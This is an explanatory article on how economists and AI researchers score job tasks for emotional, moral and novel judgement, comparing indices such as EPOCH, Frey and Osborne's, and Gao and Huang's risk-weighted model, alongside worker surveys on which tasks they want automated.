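# Job tasks judged to need emotional, moral or novel judgement, and what AI should be allowed to automate

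## Tasks, automation and three kinds of human judgement

Researchers who study AI and work want to know which parts of people's jobs AI systems can do, and which parts should stay with people even if AI could do them. Arguments for keeping work with people usually concern tasks that seem to need a human, such as calming an upset client, deciding what is fair, or dealing with a situation that no manual covers. Economists and computer scientists now score thousands of work tasks for demands like these, and they survey workers and the public about what AI should take over. Governments, professional bodies and companies that want to reserve decisions for people have to say which decisions, and why.

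### Why researchers study tasks

A job consists of many tasks, and a new technology seldom affects all of them. Software might take over most of a bank manager's report-reading, for example, but leave hiring unchanged. Economists have built on this observation since 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but complement them in non-routine analytical and interpersonal ones. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) traces a similar shift in AI research, from scoring whole occupations to scoring single tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) adds that tasks within one profession can differ a great deal and depend heavily on context, so a single judgement about the whole profession misses much of the detail.

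Most of this research takes its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In the 2026 release, the *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 short descriptions of work, each tied to one occupation. A statement is "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; the rest are "supplemental". Knowing the occupation can help because the wording alone may not show how the work is done. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used study of which tasks language models can speed up, gives the example of carrying out financial transactions. Gambling cage workers and online merchants both do this, but the cage worker cashes checks in person and the merchant sends a confirmation e-mail.

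A list of tasks still leaves things out. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if occupations do not really break down into tasks, their analysis would be largely invalid. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that such a list omits knowledge that people cannot put into words, the relationships that work depends on, and the order in which one task feeds into another. For example, the list for a bank manager includes approving loans but not knowing which loan officer always overstates a customer's prospects. The criticism applies most strongly to work that mixes procedure with judgement, which is the work at issue here.

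### Automation, augmentation and exposure

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for tasks that AI does from start to finish with little or no human involvement, and "augmentation" for tasks where AI helps but a person keeps the main responsibility and the authority to decide. MIT Sloan, the business school behind the EPOCH framework for scoring human capabilities, instead defines automation as transferring a task from a person to a machine, and augmentation as making a worker more productive, in that task or in others.

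The two definitions conflict when AI recommends a decision on every file and a manager signs each recommendation unread. The manager gets through more files, so this is augmentation by the productivity test. By Ranjit and colleagues' responsibility test, it looks much more like automation. The responsibility test is more useful for deciding what AI should be allowed to do, because a manager can sign a decision without making it.

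Exposure is a weaker notion than either. A task is exposed if AI could do it or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Under the standard definition, from Eloundou and colleagues, access to a language model would have to cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The definition does not distinguish between helping a worker and displacing one.

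In the scoring, a task that a chatbot alone can speed up gets 1, a task that would need extra software gets ½, and any other task gets 0. The ½ is a convention, and it greatly affects the results. In 2023 the team estimated that about 15% of US work tasks met the standard with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top. Mouchel and colleagues, who rebuilt the index with newer models, conclude that it is impossible to determine from data how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. Whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 one depends on how much credit is given.

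Ranjit and colleagues instead count a task as exposed if it ranks in the top quarter of an index built from AI patents. The word "exposed" can therefore refer to different tasks in two papers, and it doesn't mean in either one that AI will or should do them.

### Emotional, moral and novelty demands

Ranjit and colleagues wrote survey items about the human side of a task, based on EPOCH (Empathy, Presence, Opinion, Creativity and Hope). Workers rated their agreement with each item on a five-point scale. The items on empathy, opinion and creativity give working definitions of three things a task can require.

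Emotional demand is the degree to which this item describes a task: "This task requires recognizing and responding appropriately to the emotions of others." Planning a funeral service with a widow requires a great deal of this, while reconciling two ledgers requires hardly any. Noticing that a customer is angry is not enough, because the response must also be appropriate. The item doesn't specify whether the person responding must feel anything, which starts to matter once software can produce an appropriate reply.

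Moral demand is the degree to which a task fits the item "This task involves making decisions that require moral reasoning, accountability, or subjective judgment". A task can require one of these without the others. Somebody may have to answer for a result that took only simple arithmetic, and competent people may disagree about a typeface when no moral issue is involved. It is unclear from a high rating which of the three the rater had in mind, though they have different implications for AI. A better model might reason better about fairness, but that improvement alone would not give an injured party anyone to hold responsible.

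Workers rated a task's novelty demand by responding to the statement "This task requires generating novel ideas, approaches, or solutions beyond standard procedures." Because the statement compares the task with standard procedures, novelty demand depends partly on how much of the work an employer has written down. The same unusual case may require a new solution at a small firm but be covered by the manual at a large one.

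### Four separate questions

A rating on any of these scales describes a task. Getting from "this task calls for moral judgement" to "AI should not do this task" means answering several questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. What does the task require? People who know the work can describe it, and observers can check the description.
2. Can AI do it? Tests of AI systems on the task give the best evidence, and expert estimates a weaker kind.
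3. Do people want AI to do it? Surveys can find out, once the researcher has settled which people to ask.
4. Should AI be permitted to do it? The answer needs facts, and also reasons about harm, fairness, rights and responsibility.

Even careful studies can confuse whether AI can do a task with whether it is allowed to. Eloundou and colleagues asked human annotators and the language model GPT-4 whether such a model could save time on a task. Both tended to have trouble answering when a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, as in counselling or making decisions.

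Shao and colleagues treat workers' answers on their Human Agency Scale as the level of human involvement that workers desire. The scale runs from H1, where AI does the task alone, to H5, where continuous human involvement is essential. But they ask workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which concerns what the task requires. Their question about automation desire measures what workers want more directly. It begins "If an AI system can do this task for you completely" and then they ask how much the worker wants that, so workers don't have to judge whether AI is capable of the task.

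Lund and colleagues warn that exposure scores measure what technology can do and cannot determine what it should do, and they look to workers' preferences to help decide that. Those preferences are relevant, but a worker's wish to keep a task is not the same as a reason to forbid everyone else from giving it to AI.

### One loan decision, four answers

One of the 17 tasks that O*NET lists for financial managers is "Approve, reject, or coordinate the approval or rejection of lines of credit", along with commercial, property and personal loans. A line of credit lets a borrower draw money as needed up to a set limit. For example, a bank branch manager might have to decide whether a small bakery gets one.

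What the task requires depends on what it is taken to include. The moral demand is the easiest to see, because the manager must treat similar applicants the same way, ignore the owner's ethnicity or membership of the same golf club, and answer for the result. The emotional demand arises when someone has to tell the baker that the application was rejected. This may not be the manager's job, since the database's entry for *Credit Authorizers, Checkers, and Clerks* includes notifying customers of acceptance or rejection. Raters will score the task high on emotion if they picture the manager sitting across a desk from a disappointed baker, and low if they picture a form on a screen.

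Lending can require novel judgement when an application is unusual. According to O*NET's *Loan Officers* entry, officers approve loans within set limits and refer the others to management, so managers receive the unusual applications. Some are unusual only because they are large. But a bakery may have lost half a year's sales to roadworks, so that its accounts look far worse than its prospects, and the lending rules may not cover that situation.

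Shao and colleagues describe a related task, the credit analyst's assessment of lending risk, as a mixture of data analysis, risk evaluation and decision-making, and AI may be better at some of these than at others. Suppose the manager spends two hours studying the file and half an hour deciding, and AI cuts the study to thirty minutes. The total falls from 150 minutes to 60, a saving of 60%. The task now counts as exposed, at half weight if the AI needs special software to reach the bank's records, even though the manager makes the decision as before. The bank would have to test separately whether AI could also make the decision, by comparing default rates, checking how the system treats similar applicants, and trying it on cases like the bakery's.

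People differ in what they want automated. The manager may be glad to hand over the paperwork but still want to make the decision. The baker may want a person who will listen to the story about the roadworks, while another applicant, who suspects the manager of prejudice, would rather take a chance on software.

None of this determines what the rules should allow. Even if AI predicted defaults better than the manager and everyone at the bank favoured using it, a regulator could still object that rejected applicants had no way to learn the reason or contest it. Conversely, a manager may regard loan approval as deeply moral work and resent losing it, but that would be a weak reason for a ban if applicants got fairer and quicker answers from a machine. Automation might also be allowed only in part. A bank might let AI approve loans alone but require a person for every refusal, or for every case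 outside its lending rules.

### Who does the judging

Several people could judge the task in the loan example, and the studies differ in which of them they ask. Shao and colleagues asked workers only about tasks in their own occupations that they said they knew. Ranjit and colleagues kept only tasks that at least three workers called very or extremely familiar. These workers know parts of the job that task statements leave out. They also have a stake in the answer. A financial manager who rates loan approval as needing human judgement may be describing the job, defending it, or both.

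Shao and colleagues had AI experts rate how capable AI is of doing each task, because workers may know little about what current systems can do. They used 52 experts, with at least two rating each task. Experts can in turn be unfamiliar with the jobs they are rating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they may have misjudged how reliably a model would perform in unfamiliar ones.

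The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of the public by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School. Each of 2,357 US adults rated a sample drawn from 940 occupations, first for today's AI and then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at lower cost. Asking twice separates objections to AI's present performance from objections that no improvement would remove. Members of the public are also the borrowers, patients and parents whom the work affects, so their views bear on what AI should be allowed to do in a way that workers' views of their workloads may not. But respondents judged whole occupations, mostly other people's, so a rating of financial managers does not show whether the respondent objects to AI approving loans or only to AI recruiting staff.

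A language model often does the rating. Ranjit and colleagues collected workers' ratings for 171 tasks, then prompted GPT-4o to answer as a worker would for 10,131 tasks. Model and human ratings mostly agreed, but the EPOCH items accounted for the largest share of wide gaps. GPT-4o described reviewing and classifying survey data as a routine procedure with few emotional demands, while a human rater stressed the task's creative and moral side.

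The choice of model also affects the ratings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same tasks and the same instructions for rating exposure. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, although the models ranked jobs in a broadly similar order. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites a finding by Yin and colleagues that three models applying the 2023 exposure rubric agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. Its own ratings, made with a different rubric and newer models, agreed much more closely, so both the instructions and the models deserve scrutiny. Even close agreement does not prove accuracy because, as Henseke and colleagues note, comparing models cannot reveal a bias that all of them share. This is a serious worry for emotional and moral demands, since a model asked whether approving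 a loan takes moral judgement may simply repeat the common opinion in its training text.

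## How researchers score tasks for human demands

Scoring tasks for human demands requires a theory of what machines can't do. Economists have revised their theories several times since 2003, usually after software did something they had thought it couldn't. The resulting classifications use quite different methods, but most assume that machines can't do work that calls for empathy, moral judgement or originality, and some include that assumption in their scoring instructions.

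### Routine and non-routine work

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. A task was non-routine if people could do it but nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. This distinction has little to do with how easy the work is. Adding up a thousand figures is routine, even though it is tiring. Recognising a colleague in a crowd takes no effort, but it was non-routine because no programmer could have written down how people do it.

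"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) uses ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, because no direct measure of how routine a job's tasks were was available. A job's mathematics requirement represented non-routine analytical work, and its requirement for direction, control and planning represented non-routine interpersonal work. Three more ratings covered routine cognitive, routine manual and non-routine manual work. Between 1960 and 1998, work shifted from routine tasks towards non-routine analytical and interpersonal ones, and the shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest.

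Accounting clerks are a typical case because they follow set procedures to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Autor and Thompson, both at MIT, find that automating routine tasks has lowered employment but often raised wages in the occupations that relied on those tasks. They explain that if software takes the simpler part of a job, the rest demands more expertise and fewer people can do it.

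The 2003 theory assumes that a programmer must give a machine its rules, but machine-learning systems infer patterns from examples. The paper's examples of non-routine work included medical diagnosis, legal writing and truck driving, and software now does some of all three. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, describe non-routine cognitive work as the main target of current AI. Writing a persuasive letter still fits the 2003 definition of non-routine work, since nobody can write out the rules for it, but that no longer means a machine can't do it.

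### Three engineering bottlenecks

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked which obstacles to automation would remain once computers could use machine learning on large amounts of data. Their paper, *The Future of Employment* (working paper 2013, journal version 2017), named three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Robots struggled in cluttered spaces and with irregular objects, and nobody knew how to program creativity. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the social intelligence bottleneck, which was that algorithms could imitate parts of social interaction but could not recognise and respond to emotions in real time.

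Frey and Osborne turned this into a number for each occupation in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt confident about.
2. They described every occupation by nine O*NET variables. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
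3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels, so that it learned how the chance of an "automatable" label varied with the nine variables.
4. They applied the model to 702 occupations and called those with a probability above 70% high-risk. These occupations held about 47% of US jobs.

The 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that computers could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, although it became famous as a forecast of job losses. It also depends heavily on the machine-learning researchers' opinions, because the model extends their labels for 70 occupations to the rest and cannot correct errors in those labels.

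Two of the three bottlenecks match emotional and novelty demand fairly well. Moral demand is missing, since none of the nine variables measures ethical judgement or accountability. Because the scores cover whole occupations, loan officers scored 0.98 and financial managers 0.069, although both approve and reject loans.

### EPOCH

In *The EPOCH of AI: Human-Machine Complementarities at Work*, Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT Sloan ask which human capabilities make up for AI's shortcomings. They identified five groups of capabilities by looking at how people cope with problems that statistical learning handles badly and by interviewing experts. *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* (2025), an essay that quotes the paper at length, lists five such problems. In his lecture slides, *The EPOCH of AI* (2026), Rigobon pairs each problem with the best available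 machine workaround.

| Limit of machine learning | Where it causes trouble | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Small data | Rare events, or people with few records | Useful assumptions built into the model's design |
| Extrapolation | Situations unlike the training data | Planning for the worst case within a range that people specify |
| Several justifiable outcomes | Ethical conflicts with no single right answer | Alignment training, which steers a model towards outcomes its developers choose |
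| Relationships | Work that depends on other people's beliefs and feelings | Simulations with several AI agents, mostly with human input |
| Subjective beliefs | Acting on principle against what the data suggest | Filtering the data, or keeping a person in the process |

Rigobon labels most of these workarounds "externally imposed", meaning that someone outside the model has to supply the limits or values. This is a weaker claim than saying that machines cannot do the work. A model with alignment training may handle an ethical conflict acceptably, but its developers will have decided in advance what counts as acceptable.

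The five groups are broader than their one-word names suggest:

- **Empathy** covers emotional intelligence, altruism, cooperation and communication, as in social work and teaching.
- **Presence** covers physical presence, trust, non-verbal cues and spontaneous conversation, as in nursing and hairdressing.
- **Opinion** covers moral judgement, accountability and integrity, and also critical thinking, causal reasoning and intuition. Judges, scientists and managers need a lot of it.
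- **Creativity** covers curiosity, imagination, originality and challenging conventions, as in design.
- **Hope** covers vision, optimism, grit, motivation and leadership, as in starting a company.

The opinion group makes it hard to isolate moral demand. A scientist who spots a flaw in an experiment and a judge who passes sentence both need "opinion", but only the judge's task raises the question of who may decide another person's fate. Rigobon also warns that the capabilities are human but "not necessarily universally good". For example, the list includes gut feeling, and a bank manager's gut feeling about a bakery owner may be prejudice.

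Loaiza and Rigobon define a capability as a combination of individual skill and social institutions. A judge can settle a hard case partly because precedents, appeals and professional rules make the decision acceptable. By this definition, AI falls short partly because it has no place in those institutions, and a better model alone would not give it one.

To score the work, Loaiza and Rigobon took nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks and sorted them into 750 clusters, because task descriptions are so specific to occupations that similar work is hard to spot. One cluster gathers the design reviews that game designers, engravers and digital imaging workers carry out. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings*, each cluster then received three scores:

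- the EPOCH score, for how much the work relies on the five groups of capabilities;
- the risk-of-substitution score, for how likely AI is to take the work over completely;
- the potential-for-augmentation score, for how much AI could help people do more.

The scores are separate, so a task can rate high on more than one. The augmentation score also has to account for gains in other tasks, such as the extra time a counsellor has for clients when AI writes up the notes. Downes (2026), a critic of the framework, quotes a version of the method that computes the automation and augmentation scores only for whole occupations. An employer could not use those occupation-level scores to decide which of a counsellor's tasks to hand over to AI.

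Loaiza describes using large language models to evaluate human capabilities across the American workforce, so the worry that models repeat common opinion applies here too. Downes objects that the metric depends on a good analysis of how AI's capabilities compare with people's, which does not exist yet.

*Augmented Human Capital* (2026) also scores substitution and augmentation separately, using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 18,796 O*NET tasks from 0 to 100 on each. The averages were 39.7 for substitution and 48.8 for augmentation, and the most common kind of help was decision support, at 46% of tasks. The paper has no separate rating for empathy or ethics, so readers can't tell from a low substitution score why a person is still needed.

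### What EPOCH scores have to do with employment

Loaiza and Rigobon report that American work became more "human-intensive" between 2016 and 2024. Tasks that O*NET added in 2024 had higher EPOCH scores than both the tasks already in the database and those that disappeared that year, according to MIT Sloan. Workers also did high-scoring tasks more often. Occupations with higher EPOCH scores gained employment between 2016 and 2023. All five groups of capabilities were positively associated with growth, hope most strongly and opinion second.

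These are correlations, and Loaiza and Rigobon call their regression models "non-causal" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the period passed before language models could have affected hiring much. An ageing population needs more nurses regardless of what software can do, and a growing firm hires more managers. The comparison of new and old tasks is also weakened because O*NET's list changes when its staff revise descriptions as well as when work itself changes.

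Employment fell where the risk-of-substitution score was high, and fell less where the potential-for-augmentation score was high. MIT Sloan explains that firms whose workers become more productive can produce more without hiring. The fall in employment in jobs with high augmentation scores fits poorly with the school's headline message that AI is more likely to complement workers than to replace them. A high augmentation score doesn't mean a job is safe, because an office can employ fewer workers even when AI helps all of them.

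### An index from Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things any toddler can do, such as picking up a toy. A common explanation is that evolution has had a very long time to make humans good at seeing and moving, and hardly any to make them good at algebra. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) uses this idea to estimate which tasks can be automated in principle, and hopes the scores will last longer than scores based on what current models can do.

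Each task gets 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with higher numbers meaning easier to automate:

- **Performance variance (PV):** how much trained professionals differ in how well they do the task. Large differences suggest that evolution has not optimised people for it.
- **Data abundance (DA):** how many digital examples of the task exist.
- **Tacit knowledge (TK):** how little the task depends on know-how that people can't easily put into words. A task that takes years of experience scores 0.
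- **Algorithmic gap (AG):** how small an advantage the human brain has in doing it.

The task's score is the plain average:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{4}(PV + DA + TK + AG)$$

Three AI models rated the tasks: OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An occupation's score is the average rating of its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

Human demands enter the index mainly through the algorithmic gap. The models' instructions list social-emotional processing and creative synthesis as areas where the brain is more efficient. They also tell the models to consider what a task "fundamentally requires, not current technological limitations". The index is therefore built on the assumption that emotional and creative work favours people, but the algorithmic gap makes up only a quarter of the score. Suppose a model rates designing a logo 2 for variance, 2 for data, 1 for tacit knowledge and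 0 for the algorithmic gap. The task then scores 1.25, above the midpoint of the scale, despite the lowest possible rating on the component that covers creativity. Graphic designers ranked among the most exposed occupations.

Management was one of the three most exposed job categories, along with science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), while construction, agriculture and maintenance were the least exposed. But Loaiza and Rigobon treat vision and leadership as strengths that AI lacks. The disagreement comes more from different starting assumptions than from evidence about managers. In Schaal's theory, large differences between good and bad managers are a sign that the work is open to automation, whereas Loaiza and Rigobon consider leadership human-intensive regardless of how much people differ in their talent for it.

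Schaal's results correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, and negatively with three AI exposure indices that predate language models, including Frey and Osborne's. The 0.72 correlation gives some reassurance about the wording of the instructions, but it can't rule out a bias that the models share. Gemini completed only about 60% of its ratings, and it rated almost any job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed. The tacit-knowledge factor also tends to move in the opposite direction from the other three, so averaging partly cancels it out. For example, a senior engineer's work may involve a lot of data and still depend on experience nobody has recorded, and a single score can't show both.

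### Adding the cost of mistakes

A bank may decline to automate a decision that AI can make if a mistake could bring a lawsuit. Gao and Huang's April 2026 model therefore scores both feasibility and risk for 2,087 "detailed work activities", the smaller actions that O*NET links to tasks. Four open language models rated each activity's technical feasibility from 0 to 3 and the damage a failure would do from 1 to 5. At feasibility 3, a language model can do the activity alone, and at 2 it needs tools such as web search. At 1, a company must connect it to older systems or hardware, and at 0 a person is required. Risk 4 means legal action, a reputational crisis or a major safety incident, and risk 5 means danger to life, loss of a licence or bankruptcy.

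A fixed rule turns the two ratings into an automation index:

| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task then gets the score of its least automatable activity. Suppose a loan decision involves three activities. Summarising the file rates 3 for feasibility and 2 for risk, which gives a score of 1.0. Checking the accounts rates 2 for feasibility and 3 for risk, which gives 0.5. Making the decision rates 2 for feasibility and 4 for risk, since a rejected applicant might sue, which gives 0.3. The whole task therefore scores 0.3, although the average is 0.6. Gao and Huang prefer the minimum because a person may have to rejoin the process if even one step is unsafe to automate. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance,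 and only 41 of 923 occupations reach 0.6.

Care work scores low partly because the raters' instructions set feasibility at 0 for "highly nuanced emotional support, or critical moral and legal final decisions". Home health aides score 0.02, but a model following those instructions could hardly rate the emotional parts of the job above 0. If a rater regards approving a loan as a critical legal decision, the loan task drops from 0.3 to 0, even though, as Loaiza and Rigobon note, AI already assesses credit risk. The instructions have no similar rule for originality, and poets and creative writers score 0.64. Gao and Huang tried stricter and looser versions of the table and found almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But all the versions used the same ratings, so this check doesn't test whether the instruction about emotional and moral work was right.

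Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. Where the four models disagreed most, experts in risk and management rated risk at 2.86 on average, compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang attribute the difference to the caution of people who must answer for the result. But where the models agreed with each other, the same experts rated risk slightly lower than the models did, at 3.65 compared with 3.80. Across all 100 activities, the gap is less than a tenth of a point, which is weak evidence that people are generally more cautious than the models.

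Treating liability separately from ability is an improvement, because the two need different remedies. But the risk rating measures how bad a failure would be and leaves out how often failures happen. A system that fails once in a million attempts gets the same zero as one that fails once in ten, and nobody compares either system's failure rate with that of a tired human. Driving would rate 5 because self-driving cars can kill people, yet driverless taxis already operate in some cities.

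### Do human demands still mark technical limits?

Broady and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July 2026, revisited Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks and concluded that progress since 2017 has "narrowed or eliminated" many of them. They consider the creative bottleneck overcome, citing AI-written text, jokes, music and computer code. They are more cautious about social intelligence. Language models now do well on tests of emotional intelligence, but Broady and colleagues think that responding properly to people's emotions may need further development. Their evidence on perception and manipulation comes largely from demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers after dropping an object. These show that the old obstacles are not absolute, but such robots may still be unreliable in workplaces such as building sites.

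So a rating that a task needs empathy or originality is no longer evidence that AI is unable to do it. For example, MIT Sloan names public relations specialist as a job that often needs high levels of EPOCH skills, but the job is also among the 40 occupations with the highest "AI applicability", a score that Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. The score reflects how much of an occupation's work people bring to Copilot and how successfully it helps.

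The scoring instructions in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) count any part of a task as a human advantage if people do it more effectively, if law or institutions require a person to do it, or if it "LOSES ITS VALUE if performed by AI". A better model can remove the first advantage, but a legal requirement stays until somebody changes the law. Whether a eulogy loses its value if AI writes it depends on what the mourners care about. The instructions combine all three into one percentage, so the final score doesn't distinguish a task that AI does badly from one that it does well but isn't allowed to do.

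The Inter-American Development Bank also includes the ethical, regulatory and social context of a job in its index. Judges score as harder to replace than credit analysts, although both make decisions that affect people's well-being. That may be a sensible prediction about what societies will accept, but citing the judges' score as proof that AI lacks judicial judgement would be circular.

Loaiza and Rigobon's examples from finance mix these reasons too. They argue that AI is poor at assessing people whom banks have long excluded, because so little data on them exists. This is a technical limit that better data or methods could reduce. They also argue that clients want a human adviser when markets are uncertain. MIT Sloan quotes a line from their paper, "Only in small stakes do we trust a chat box." This argument is about trust, and clients could continue to distrust software even if it gave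 better advice than their adviser.

Employment figures can test whether the scores were useful as predictions, though they can't settle what machines are able to do. Broady and colleagues matched 70 occupations to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and followed them from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the 36 high-risk occupations and 6% in the 18 moderate-risk ones. It rose by an average of 8% in the 16 low-risk ones, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. These averages are fragile because they count every occupation equally, however many people it employs. Among the high-risk occupations, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and rose by 131% for fashion and other models. Without fashion and other models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average.

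The 70 occupations are also an odd sample, drawn only from the 40 highest and 40 lowest in AI applicability. Over the same five years, total employment grew by about 4% in the high-applicability occupations and fell by about 1% in the low-applicability ones. The pandemic falls in the middle of the period, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of the changes. The figures stop in 2024, so they are of little use for judging the effects of the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

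### How a score goes out of date

Comparing Frey and Osborne's scores with Gao and Huang's for the same occupations shows how much a classification depends on which machines its designers had in mind.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Gao and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 0.688 |
| Editors | 0.055 | 0.701 |
| Historians | 0.44 | 0.647 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.672 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.020 |
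| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.000 |
| Oral surgeons | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation over a decade or two, whereas Gao and Huang's index covers the next one to three years and includes the consequences of mistakes. Because the numbers measure different things, the order of occupations matters more than the scores, and several occupations have switched ends. Mathematicians went from among the safest to third most exposed of 923 occupations, while cement masons went from near-certain automation to no exposure. Neither job changed much in between. Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over work that needed little originality or persuasion, but language models turned out to be much better at working with symbols than robots were at physical work such as laying cement.

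A school-leaver who chose a career by the 2017 figures would have avoided roofing and might have gone into editing. A government that used them to decide which jobs to protect would have made the same mistake on a larger scale. Gao and Huang expect their feasibility ratings to need redoing within six to twelve months, and by December 2026 most of that time has passed since they published them in April.

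Scores depend on the country as well as the date. Raters for the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) judge whether AI is more likely to replace people or assist them with a task in a specific country around 2026, so a task's category can vary by country. A firm may keep people on work that software does elsewhere if wages are low or records are on paper.

Schaal hopes to avoid the problem by scoring what a task fundamentally requires, but the instructions still include a 2025 view of what the brain does better than a neural network. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* instead scores each task at four stages of AI capability, to show which human advantages shrink as AI improves. Its instructions still fix one answer in advance by telling the rater that AI cannot do work requiring bodily presence or manual dexterity "at any current stage".

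## What workers say about their own tasks

Several research teams have surveyed workers about their own tasks since 2024, but asked different questions. Some asked whether workers want AI to do a task, and others asked how much human involvement it needs, whether AI could do it, or how automation will affect their jobs. A worker can answer these questions differently without contradiction. A loan officer might believe that software could process applications, want it to, and still expect the change to harm loan officers.

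### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked workers directly whether they wanted AI to automate their tasks. They started with 2,131 O*NET tasks, in 287 occupations, that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through LinkedIn, the paid-survey site Prolific and the freelancing site Upwork. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had answers from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

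Each worker first talked aloud about their job and about AI, because people tend to reflect more naturally when speaking than when typing. For each task, workers considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their jobs, then rated how much they wanted the task automated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

For 46.1% of tasks the average rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. With so many tasks near the middle, the share counted as positive depends heavily on the cut-off. A 3 on this scale means "moderately", so a task that averages 2.9 counts as negative even though its workers would like AI to do a fair amount of it. An average of 3 could also come from workers who are split between wanting to hand over everything and nothing. So the 46.1% is more useful for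 comparing kinds of work than as a count of tasks that workers would give up.

In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a positive average rating from workers. Workers in that sector were not against AI in general, but they objected to it doing the part of the job that they regard as their own. One wanted it to make the workflow less repetitive but added "No content creation", and another would use it to manage projects but never to replace artists.

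When workers rated their desire to automate a task at 3 or higher, their most common reason was to free up time for high-value work, which they chose in 69.4% of cases. They cited repetitive work and the chance of better quality in 46.6% each, and stress in 25.5%. Workers were less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed or that they feared losing their jobs over, but both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22), so most of the variation in what they want to automate must have other causes.

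In the spoken interviews, 28.0% of participants said something fearful or negative when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work. Within that group, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability (about 13% of all participants), 23.0% feared that it would replace them (about 6%), and 16.3% said that it lacked human qualities (about 5%). The last group includes people who worried about losing the human touch, creative control, or their say in decisions.

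These workers raised their objections without being asked for any, so a direct question would probably have produced more. But few said that their tasks needed a human being as such, which would be odd if most of them believed it. The most common worry was about mistakes, which better software could reduce.

### How much human involvement workers ask for

Workers also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, and Shao and colleagues took the most common answer as the task's level. H3, an equal partnership between the worker and AI, was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. The 52 AI experts rated the same tasks, and workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of them. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower level for about a quarter.

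The 47.5% has several possible explanations. Workers may prefer to stay involved, although the survey asked how much collaboration the task would need. They may know of practical problems that an AI researcher would not think of. Or they may underestimate AI. If workers have noticed real dangers, that is a good reason to keep a person on the task, whereas an underestimate should fade as people use better systems. The survey can't separate these explanations. The experts' ratings aren't a firm benchmark either, since the experts agreed with each other only moderately on this scale (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

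Disagreement was often greatest in occupations where experts thought AI could do most tasks alone. Experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose H5, a level the experts reserved for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Gao and Huang, by contrast, scored editors among the easiest occupations to automate. Editors may work on the same text as proofreaders, but they also decide what it should say and negotiate with its author, which may be why they consider themselves essential.

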